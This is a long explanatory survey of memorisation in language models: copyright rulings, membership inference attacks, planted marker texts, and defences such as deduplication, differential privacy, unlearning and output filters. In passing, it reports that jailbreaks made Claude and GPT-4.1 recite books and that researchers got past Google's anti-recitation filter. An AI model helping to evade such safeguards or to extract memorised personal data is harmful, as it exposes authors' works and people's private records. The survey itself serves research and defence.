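Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in two similar American cases, against Meta and Anthropic, offered no compelling evidence of substantial extraction. A group of authors brought the first case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, over the training of Llama. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's comparison of court cases, quotes the June 2025 judgment, according to which an expert using adversarial prompts could get no more than fifty words and punctuation marks from the plaintiffs' books out of any Llama model. The judge saw little sign that the model could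 replace the books, and found for Meta.

Kadrey, the plaintiff after whom the case is named, wrote *Sandman Slim*, a novel of which Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost nothing. If J.K. Rowling had been the plaintiff, the same expert might have extracted most of a book. "Rare" is therefore a fair description of the average book or conversation, but a poor guide to any particular work. The defence that the output was "provoked" is stronger for some products than for others. Claude and GPT-4.1 reproduced books only after a jailbreak, and paying $120 to have a chatbot recite Harry Potter is an expensive way to get a copy. Cooper and colleagues remarked in their earlier work on Llama that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". Gemini and Grok, however, began to recite when asked, without a jailbreak.

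**Munich.** GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which it says ChatGPT also reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court Munich I largely ruled in GEMA's favour. The court compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers, as PwC's *LG München* describes, and concluded that the texts were too long and complex to match by chance. It therefore found that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters in a reproducible form. EU law covers reproduction "in any form", and the court held that this includes a set of probabilities.

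The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also found that entering a simple prompt does not make the user liable for the output instead of OpenAI, Thyagarajan reports in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*. OpenAI has appealed, and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court.

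A week before the Munich ruling, the English High Court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI for using its pictures to train Stable Diffusion. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, reports that Getty dropped its main copyright claim during the trial, partly because it could not prove that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. That left its argument that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an infringing copy, but only if it had at some point contained a copy. She concluded that the weights "do not store an infringing copy" and are purely the product of learned patterns and features.

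Her finding concerned Getty's works. If it described image generators in general, it would be hard to reconcile with the hundred or so training images that Carlini, Hayes and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion in 2023, but the researchers did not draw those images from Getty's archive. More importantly, the law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed that the model stored copies. Getty argued that the model infringed anyway, because making it in the United Kingdom would have been unlawful. The Munich court considered lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, while the London court had no such claim to decide. The two courts may well disagree on the law, but they made their decisions on different evidence.

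Getty did win a small part of its case on trade marks, because some generated images carried its watermark. That watermark appears on many photographs, so a model can learn to draw it without memorising any one of them.

In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, a short High Court ruling of 16 December 2025, the trial judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said the meaning of "infringing copy" was a question of law on which reasonable lawyers may differ, and which no court had previously considered for an AI model. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in 2026. If the court decides that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy of the work, extraction evidence will matter less in English cases than in German ones.

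In July 2026 the Munich court went further and ruled for GEMA against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs, in a case about six compositions. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges heard about academic work on extraction and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still holds a copy of the picture or song. They found infringement in the model's training, memorisation and outputs, and in offering it to the public. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages.

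The comparison with MP3 fits a song that a user can extract from the model, but it fits the model as a whole less well. An MP3 file holds all of one recording, while a model holds recoverable versions of only a small part of its training data. A court that follows the comparison will therefore need evidence for each work, which extraction tests supply.

The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the question for Germany and the other member states. IRIS Merlin reports that the Munich court, in its OpenAI judgment, pointed to a pending Hungarian case, C-250/25, that raises related questions of interpretation. Google is the defendant in that case, which concerns its chatbot's use of press articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable if Gemini's answers infringe copyright. The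 opinion does not bind the judges.

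## Can an outsider tell whether a record was used in training?

Extraction can give an attacker text they have never seen. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, such as an email or a hospital file, and wants to know whether a particular model was trained on it. The answer is often harmless, as when the record is a Wikipedia article. It is sensitive when the people in the training set share something private, such as being patients of an HIV clinic, because confirming that someone's record was included reveals that fact about them.

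In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues distinguish membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. A model that links a visible trait to a disease lets people make guesses about anyone with that trait, even if the developer never used that person's data. Membership inference concerns the additional risk to people whose data went into the model. This risk tends to be higher when the model was trained on data from few people. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise a lot.

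Shokri and colleagues attacked Google and Amazon services that trained classifiers for customers. They knew nothing about the classifiers' design, so they trained "shadow models" to imitate them, using data they had chosen themselves. Because they knew which records each shadow model had trained on, they could train another model to recognise how answers about those records differ from answers about new ones. This model's median accuracy on classifiers trained on 10,000 shopping records was 94% for Google's service and 74% for Amazon's. On Texas hospital discharge records, it was over 70%.

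### Comparing models trained with and without the record

The simplest membership test checks whether the model's loss on the record is low. This works badly because some records are easy for any model to predict, whether or not it trained on them. Carlini, Chien and colleagues correct for this in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) by comparing the model's loss on a record with the losses of other models on the same record, some trained on it and some not.

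Their attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target, half with the record in the training data and half without. Each model's confidence in the correct answer, *p*, is converted to a score, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because scores on this scale roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the rest, then works out how likely the target model's score is under each:

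Λ = p(score | trained with the record) / p(score | trained without it)

Suppose the scores average 3 with the record and 1 without it, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target model scores 3.5, Λ is about 20, which means this score is about 20 times more likely if the model trained on the record than if it didn't. For a commonplace record, the two curves nearly coincide, so Λ stays close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing. Differential privacy defends against this attack by limiting how much the two curves can differ.

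### Why average accuracy misleads

Researchers used to judge membership tests mainly by their average accuracy on a set in which half the records were used in training. Carlini and colleagues object that average accuracy hides what matters to an attacker. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first violates anyone's privacy.

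Real tests have this problem too. On an image classifier, the simple loss test was about 60% accurate. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the test most confidently labels as members, only 48% were members. The test did well on average because it was good at recognising non-members.

Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members that the test finds) at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Their likelihood-ratio attack had an average accuracy of 63.8%, only slightly better than the 59.6% of Shokri and colleagues' shadow-model attack on the same kind of classifier. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the likelihood-ratio attack found 8.4% of the members, while the shadow-model attack found 0.3%.

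False positives matter so much because most of the records that an attacker might test are not members. Suppose that a city has 100,000 patients and a clinic has trained a model on 1,000 of them. A test that finds 90% of members and wrongly flags only 10% of non-members sounds good. But it flags 900 members and 9,900 other people, so it is wrong about 11 of every 12 people it flags. In general, if a fraction π of the candidates are members,

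share of flagged records that are members = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table applies this formula to the same city. The last two rows borrow the rates that Carlini and colleagues measured on their image classifier.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Members flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
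|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 8.4% | 0.1% | 84 | 99 | 46% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 22 | 1 | 96% |

The strictest test misses 978 of the 1,000 patients, but an attacker can be nearly certain about the few it flags. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) had already criticized studies for omitting the false-alarm rate, and argued that high rates made the attacks impractical.

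### Language models

The likelihood-ratio attack requires training many models, which is rarely affordable for large language models. Most researchers have used tests that need less computation, such as comparing the model's loss on a passage with another model's loss, or looking only at the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability. They usually report the AUC, which is the probability that a test gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

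*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five membership inference attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. The records used in training came from the training part of the Pile, and the unused records came from the part held back for testing. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except code.

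One reason is that language models train on huge data sets and usually go through them only about once, so a single passage leaves little trace. Another is that new text usually overlaps with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia passages also occurred in the training data. This overlap makes it unclear what a membership test should detect. When Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens of a training passage with random ones, the tests often rated it less likely to be training data than new text, even though it kept almost all of its content.

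Other researchers had reported AUCs of around 0.8. Many had tested models whose training data was secret, so they used text from before the model's cutoff date as members and later text as non-members. A test can then succeed by detecting the age of the text. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how easy this is in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, using classifiers that never query the model. On WikiMIA, a popular set of Wikipedia passages, the best published test found 43.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while a classifier based only on which words a passage contained found 94.7%. Such "blind" classifiers beat the best published results on all eight data sets the team examined.

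Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, tested this by replacing the supposed members in WikiMIA with older Wikipedia text that the Pythia models had not trained on. A leading test still had an AUC of 0.7, even though the dataset no longer contained any members.

Narrowing the gap in dates doesn't fully solve the problem. Das and colleagues compared scientific papers from February and March 2023, and found the later ones about 25 times as likely to contain telltale terms such as "GPT-4". *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, found strong shifts of this kind in six data sets that more than ten papers had relied on. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports the same flaw in most benchmarks that combine text with other media. One remedy is to run the same test on a second model that wasn't trained on any of the data, and to count only accuracy above this baseline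 as a sign of membership. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses this method.

### Stronger tests at a larger scale

These results could mean that language models reveal little about membership, or that tests light enough on compute to be practical were too weak. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by running the likelihood-ratio attack with a large amount of compute. The study trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 of them as references in each main attack. When models were trained for a single pass over an amount of data suited to their size, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553. The attack still beat guessing, so the models leak some information,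 but tests that use less compute are unlikely to do better in the same setting.

More passes over the training data made the attack more accurate. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. This is a reason to worry more about fine-tuning, where developers often repeat a small data set, than about pretraining. Larger models were also easier to attack when Hayes and colleagues held the amount of data fixed, and commercial models are far larger than any they trained.

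Half of the candidate passages in this experiment were members. Of the 1,000 that the attack ranked as most likely to be members, 713 were. If only 1% of the candidates had been members, as in the clinic example, about 2.4% of the passages above the same threshold would have been members. Changing the order of the training data could also reverse the attack's answer for an individual passage.

None of the 713 passages was extractable in practice. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Training on a passage can therefore be detected even when the model is very unlikely to reproduce it.

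Attackers can also use membership tests to check text they have already extracted. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, gave a 1.3-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and generated 20 continuations of each. They then used various tests to choose among the continuations. The best membership test chose correctly 51.0% of the time, compared with 50.8% for simply choosing the continuation to which the model assigned the highest probability. Both methods were wrong nearly half the time, even though the benchmark's designers had picked passages that were fairly easy to extract.

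The tests were more useful for deciding which choices to trust. At a threshold that accepted 5% of the wrong continuations, the best test accepted 40.9% of the correct ones, and plain probability accepted 37.2%. On two small models that the team had fine-tuned on emails, plain probability distinguished correctly recovered phone numbers from wrong ones with an AUC above 0.9. But this task is easier than ordinary membership inference, because the attacker already has the beginning of a real training passage and the false candidates are the model's own mistakes.

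### Membership tests as evidence

Authors would like to use membership tests to prove that a developer trained on their work, and auditors would like to use them to prove that a company used private records. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor presenting such a test to a judge. The company could respond by running the test on records that closely resemble the disputed one but were not in the training data. Rezaei and Liu found that tests often label these records as members too, so the judge would have little reason to believe the auditor's claim that the exact record was used.

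*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a writer cannot fairly accuse a developer without knowing how often the test would flag the writer's work if the model had not been trained on it. Measuring that rate would require retraining the model many times without the work, which no outsider can do for a commercial model. Running the test on other texts does not measure this rate, because a model that was not trained on the disputed work may still behave unusually on it and normally on everything else.

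Comparing text published just before the cutoff date with text published just after it reduces the difference in style, but this only helps authors who published around that time. The developer may also have last collected the website long before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested pages would be in the training data, even if older pages from the site were.

**Whole data sets.** Maini and colleagues suggest testing a large collection of an author's writing instead of a single passage. Their method, dataset inference, combines many weak membership tests to check whether the published texts score differently overall from the author's unpublished texts, such as drafts. An arbiter would run it, since it needs the model's probabilities. With about 1,000 passages, it distinguished training data from held-out data in every part of the Pile with a p-value below 0.1, and it raised no false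 alarms when comparing two held-out sets. A threshold of 0.1 is lenient for an accusation, because it would allow false alarms in up to one in ten innocent cases even if all the method's assumptions held.

*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) presents a later method for checking whether a model was trained on a particular collection of records. It needs only the model's text answers, but doesn't work reliably if the developer used less than half of the collection.

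Zhang and colleagues doubt that unpublished drafts are a fair comparison. A finished article is usually better and more complete than its drafts, and publication also changes what other people write. Suppose that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter. This argument is strongest for famous works and much weaker for an obscure report that nobody has quoted, although even that report is usually better and more complete than its drafts.

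### Planted marker texts

An author can avoid these problems by adding something random before publication. Zhang and colleagues describe a publisher that draws a meaningless string from a list of *N* possible strings and hides it in an article's web page. Later, the publisher ranks all *N* strings by how probable the model finds them. If the developer did not train on the page, the ranking is independent of the random draw, so the chance that the published string comes among the top *k* is at most

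*k* / *N*

If there are 1,000 possible strings and the test requires the publisher's string to rank in the top ten, the false-positive rate is at most 1%. The publisher doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data, but the string has to be meaningless so that nobody copies it or writes about it elsewhere.

This guarantee does not cover how often the test will succeed when the developer did use the page. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted marker texts in books before a 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on them, much as mapmakers add fictitious streets to catch copyists. Marker texts repeated 100 times within a book were undetectable. At 1,000 repetitions, markers of 100 tokens could be detected with an AUC of 0.748, still far from conclusive for a single book.

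A thousand passages of gibberish would ruin a novel, but a news site could spread them over many pages or hide them from human readers. Developers may remove exact duplicates, so *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes planting slightly different versions of each passage. Larger models may need fewer copies. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024), Wei, Wang and Jia searched BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, for hashes, the random-looking strings that programmers use to identify files. They could reliably detect hashes that had occurred at least 90 times in the training data.

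Another approach is to reword the text so that it carries a faint statistical pattern, or watermark. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) did this with sets of test questions that each made up less than 0.001% of a model's further training data. It reports detecting the use of these sets, while dataset inference flagged only two of them.

Even when a test's error rate is known, the strength of the case after a positive result depends on how likely the accusation was beforehand. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a watermark with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 73.4% in one setting. A positive result is therefore about 73 times more likely if the developer used the data than if it did not. Forensic statisticians commonly call a ratio of 10 strong evidence. But if a judge had thought the accusation only 1% likely before the test, a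 positive result would raise that to about 43%. An author with other reasons for suspicion would start from a much higher probability.

Markers can't help with copies that a developer collected before the author added them. For older works, Zhang and colleagues accept extraction as evidence, provided that the output is long and distinctive enough to rule out chance and the prompt doesn't supply it. This works for the few books that models have memorised heavily. For the rest, a negative result doesn't show that the developer left the work out, since statistical tests can usually prove only that a model trained on a work. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a system for recording evidence during training that could also prove that a model didn't train on a work.

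A court can also allow data owners to inspect a developer's training data for unauthorised use, as in a district court ruling cited in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). Inspection avoids the statistical problem, but the court still has to decide whether a paraphrase or a long quotation on someone else's website counts as the author's work.

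## What protects training data, and what does it cost?

Nobody can extract a record from a model that never trained on it. But developers train on trillions of tokens, far more than people could check, so they use software to find and remove repeated text and personal details. To protect records the software misses, developers can limit what the model learns from any one example, try to remove text from the finished model, or check the model's answers before users see them.

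### Removing duplicates and personal data

Models mostly reproduce passages that appear many times in their training data, so removing the duplicates is an obvious first step. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found duplicates in all four standard data sets they examined. One of these, C4, a cleaned-up crawl of the web, contained the same 61-word sentence 61,036 times.

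The team built one tool that looks for any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document. It joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that follows, so that identical passages end up next to each other. Another tool looks for documents that are nearly the same, such as travel adverts that differ only in the destination and the month. It splits each document into overlapping five-token sequences and compares the resulting sets, *A* and *B*:

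similarity = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Comparing every pair of documents in full would take too long, so the tool estimates their similarity from a sample of each document and then checks the likely matches more carefully. It classed 13.6% of the documents in RealNews, a collection of news articles, as near-duplicates, even though the makers of RealNews had already tried to remove them.

Lee and colleagues then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, with and without the duplicates. When the model trained on the original data generated text without a prompt, more than 1% of its tokens belonged to memorised passages. Removing duplicates cut that share to about a tenth. It is worthwhile even for a developer who doesn't care about privacy, because it shrank the data sets by up to 19%, which made training cheaper, and the resulting models were at least as good at predicting unseen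 text.

Deduplication sometimes helps less. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) found that Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile memorised only slightly less than those trained on the original. One possible reason is that the models trained on deduplicated data went through it one and a half times, which put some of the repetition back.

Near-copies are a bigger problem. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* measured how much a near-copy contributes to memorisation of the original. In the four models tested, a copy with 10% of its tokens replaced counted for at least 0.6 of an exact copy. With half its tokens replaced, it could still count for 0.13 to 0.19. Overlap in wording mattered much more than overlap in meaning.

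The same researchers looked for near-copies in SlimPajama, a large training set whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed in about 10% of their tokens. If each near-copy counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, then even after a developer deleted all but one of the exact copies, the near-copies would have the same effect as 1,800 exact ones. The effects may not add up this simply at that scale, but a tool that looks only for exact matches leaves much of the repetition in place.

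Developers use software to find and mask personal data such as names, addresses and phone numbers. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model for this purpose. For fine-tuning, *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025) compares deleting every record that contains a repeated email address with masking the personal details and keeping the records. Masking preserves the size and variety of the data set, which matters when a company has only a few thousand records.

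Some evidence suggests that leaks of personal data have become rarer. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found no personal information in the memorised outputs of any of Google's Gemma 3 models. That result covers only the passages Google sampled and the kinds of information its detector recognises. A medical note can identify a patient through an unusual job, a small town and a rare disease, none of which looks like personal data by itself.

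### Differential privacy

Filters protect only what they recognise. Differential privacy limits how much the model can depend on any one training example, whatever the example contains.

Imagine that a developer could train on either of two data sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in a single example. Training involves chance, so each data set could lead to many different models. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, give the standard definition. A training method *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of data sets and every set *O* of possible results,

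P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ e^ε × P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *O*) + δ

Including one example can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance, δ. ε is called the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means stronger protection. δ works roughly like the chance that the limit fails. Developers usually set it to about one divided by the number of examples, or lower.

The limit applies to every possible result, so it also applies to anything an attacker later does with the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It still holds if the attacker downloads the weights.

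Membership tests show what a given ε permits. A test's verdict depends on the model, so the definition limits the true-positive rate (TPR) in terms of the false-positive rate (FPR):

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members can find at most 0.74% of members. In the previous section, the best attack on an ordinary image classifier found 8.4% of members at the same false-positive rate. The table below gives the limits for several values of ε, ignoring δ. The last column assumes the attacker initially thinks there is a 1% chance the record was in the training data.

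| ε | e^ε | Most members a test can find at a 0.1% false-positive rate | Highest probability of membership after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 96.8% |
| 16 | 8.9 million | Practically all | 99.999% |

An ε of 8 or 16 therefore guarantees very little protection. However, these values set worst-case limits, and real attacks usually fall far short of them. A model trained with ε = 8 may be hard to attack in practice, but only experiments can show this.

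In ordinary training, software computes a gradient for each example in a batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that indicates how to change the weights to make the example more probable. DP-SGD, the standard private training method, changes this procedure in three ways.

1. It clips each gradient. If the gradient *g* is longer than a fixed limit *C*, the software scales it down to *g* × *C*/‖*g*‖. An unusual example, such as a page with someone's bank details, then can't change the weights more than the limit allows.
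2. It averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the result. For a batch of *B* examples, the update becomes (1/*B*) × Σ clip(*g*ᵢ) + σ*z*, where *z* is noise drawn from a bell curve and σ sets its size.
3. It counts the privacy spent. Every update reveals a little about the examples in its batch, so a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total ε from the noise, the batch size, the number of examples and the number of updates. In practice developers choose ε first and work backwards to the noise they need.

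Averaging preserves a pattern shared by thousands of examples, but the noise hides a detail found in only one. Larger batches help because each example makes up a smaller share of the average, so less noise is needed to hide it, but they also make training expensive.

McKenna and colleagues measured these trade-offs on models with up to 778 million parameters. For a given amount of computation, the best private model was typically at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. Extra computation sometimes barely helped unless the developer also had more data or accepted a larger ε.

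### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Training used batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 updates, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. This is roughly four passes over a data set of 13 trillion tokens.

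Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages and found no memorisation, even when it allowed for differences of up to 10%. Every ordinary Gemma model showed detectable memorisation on this test.

The loss of ability was large. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Gemma model of the same size and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 from 2019.

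| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google compares VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Privacy explains only part of this gap, because VaultGemma also used the older data and training recipe of Gemma 2. The gap is widest in general knowledge, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare details.

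Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested factual accuracy by having models write encyclopaedia articles from a title. Another model split each article into single claims and checked them against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the real article supported 50.4% of Gemma 3's claims and 39.5% of VaultGemma's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the real articles were all written after its training ended. On AI topics, VaultGemma did better than GPT-2 (43.2% against 27.7%), so it had learned something from newer data. The automatic checker often disagreed with human annotators, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the annotators also found more unsupported claims in the output of a privately fine-tuned model.

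Private models make things up partly because the noise flattens their predictions. This spreads the probability over more tokens, so a wrong name or date is more likely to come up. When the model has failed to learn a fact, it generates something else in its place.

In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each one appeared. With ε at 13 or below, the model learned none of them, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. These numbers don't apply to VaultGemma, because its huge batches made the noise much less disruptive. It still answers some trivia questions despite a stricter privacy budget. But at any scale, differential privacy can't distinguish a patient's address from a drug interaction described on only one web page, so it suppresses both. Feldman's argument that accuracy requires memorising some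 rare examples predicts this kind of loss.

### Why a guarantee per sequence leaves gaps

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence at a time, and a secret may appear in several. Google's software split long documents into multiple sequences, and could include the same document in the data up to seven times. To find the limit for *k* sequences, one applies the definition *k* times, which raises e^ε to

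e^(*k*ε)

δ also grows. For seven copies at ε = 2, the limit is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which hardly restricts an attacker.

*VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), explains that the model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. This is deliberate, because the model has to learn common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. But it can learn a home address the same way if people have copied the address onto dozens of websites.

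Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. They argued that most of the million random passages Google used occur only once, and that models rarely memorise such passages anyway. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the repeated passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, an ordinary model trained on a similar recipe. With five attempts per passage, the figures were 9.8% and 13.6%.

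Some of this may not be memorisation. Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that Google had trained on these passages, and they did not run the same test on similar text from outside the training data, which Cooper and colleagues consider necessary for any claim of memorisation. Gemma 2 2B is also twice the size of VaultGemma, and larger models memorise more. The result is still compatible with the guarantee, and it is a good reason not to take "no detectable memorisation" to mean that the model memorised nothing.

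A stricter version of differential privacy protects everything one person contributed. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) describes how a developer can do this by limiting the number of examples per person and then sampling people, instead of examples, for each batch. This protection requires considerably more noise, and the developer has to discard any examples over the limit. In tests on a 350-million-parameter model, private fine-tuning still gave better results than no fine-tuning.

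This works for a company that knows which customer wrote which message. It is much harder to apply to web text, where the developer often doesn't know who wrote a page. It also can't protect someone whose private details other people posted.

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released model trained with differential privacy throughout pretraining. Private fine-tuning is cheaper and gets more attention from companies. A June 2026 talk on it, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), presented VaultGemma as proof that the method works at scale.

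Fine-tuning with differential privacy also reduces accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about AI topics that were new to the model. Without differential privacy, 37.7% of the model's claims on those topics were correct. This fell to 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8, which was no better than the 32.9% it scored before fine-tuning.

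Private fine-tuning also leaves the pretraining data exposed. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on notes that partly overlap with the pretraining data, the model may already have memorised the overlapping part. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such overlaps can undermine the protection, and tests attacks on fine-tuning datasets that resemble the pretraining data to different degrees.

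### Unlearning

A developer may learn only after training that the data included something it shouldn't have, for instance because a person asks for their records to be deleted. The straightforward remedy is to delete the records and retrain from scratch, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods try to get a similar result by adjusting the finished model, for example by training it further to make the unwanted text less probable. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that these methods can damage the model's other abilities.

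It is also hard to know whether unlearning has worked. A model may stop producing a passage while traces of it remain in the weights, and an unusually low loss on the passage can reveal them. Training on unrelated text doesn't reliably erase these traces. Brief fine-tuning on related material can restore supposedly unlearned text, and so can storing the weights at lower numerical precision. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can do either, so unlearning is a weaker defence for open-weight models than for models behind an API.

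Even retraining from scratch may not be enough, because the new model can still complete a deleted passage if near-copies remain in the data. Liu and colleagues, who showed this in a retraining experiment, argue that developers should define what counts as "in the training data" according to the harm they want to prevent. Someone who asks for their phone number to be removed wants every page containing it gone, whatever else the page says. The developer then has to find all those pages, and faces the same difficulty with near-copies as in the original cleaning.

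### Filtering the answers

A developer can block memorised text in a model's output without changing the model. Software compares each answer with an index of protected text and cuts it off when a long enough run of tokens matches. Google's API applied a rule against reciting copyrighted material, but Ahmed and colleagues got past it.

The best-known objection to filtering out exact copies comes from *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). According to *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), that paper showed that language models often produce near-copies, which such a filter doesn't block. A near-copy can still reveal private information, such as someone's medical history with two words changed.

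More recent measurements strengthen the objection. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* found that approximate memorisation was on average about 24 times as common as exact memorisation, so a filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would have missed most of the memorised text.

A filter can catch more altered passages by blocking shorter matches. If a 50-token passage has five tokens replaced, the remaining 45 form at most six unbroken runs, so at least one run has eight tokens or more. A filter that blocks every eight-token match would catch the passage. But eight tokens is only about six words, and Duan and colleagues found that new text often shares sequences of that length with the training data. Such a filter would interrupt a large share of harmless answers, unless the developer used it only for a short list of protected works.

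Filters can also reveal what is in the training data. If a filter blocks only text from that data, an attacker can test whether a document was included by getting the model to repeat it and seeing whether the answer is cut off. A filter protects only the service that runs it, so it does nothing once people can download the weights.

The table assumes that the developer has applied each defence correctly.

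| Defence | What it guarantees | What it only makes less likely | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | No exact repeats above a chosen length | Memorisation of text that survives in near-copies | Some processing, usually repaid by cheaper training |
| Masking personal data | Nothing about details the software misses | Leaks of names, addresses and numbers | Some useful text lost |
| Differential privacy in pretraining | A limit on the influence of one sequence, or of one person if the developer chooses that unit | Leaks of facts repeated across many sequences or people | Very large batches, a smaller model and more factual errors |
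| Differential privacy in fine-tuning | The same limit, for the fine-tuning data only | Leaks of records that overlap with the pretraining data | Less learned from the new data |
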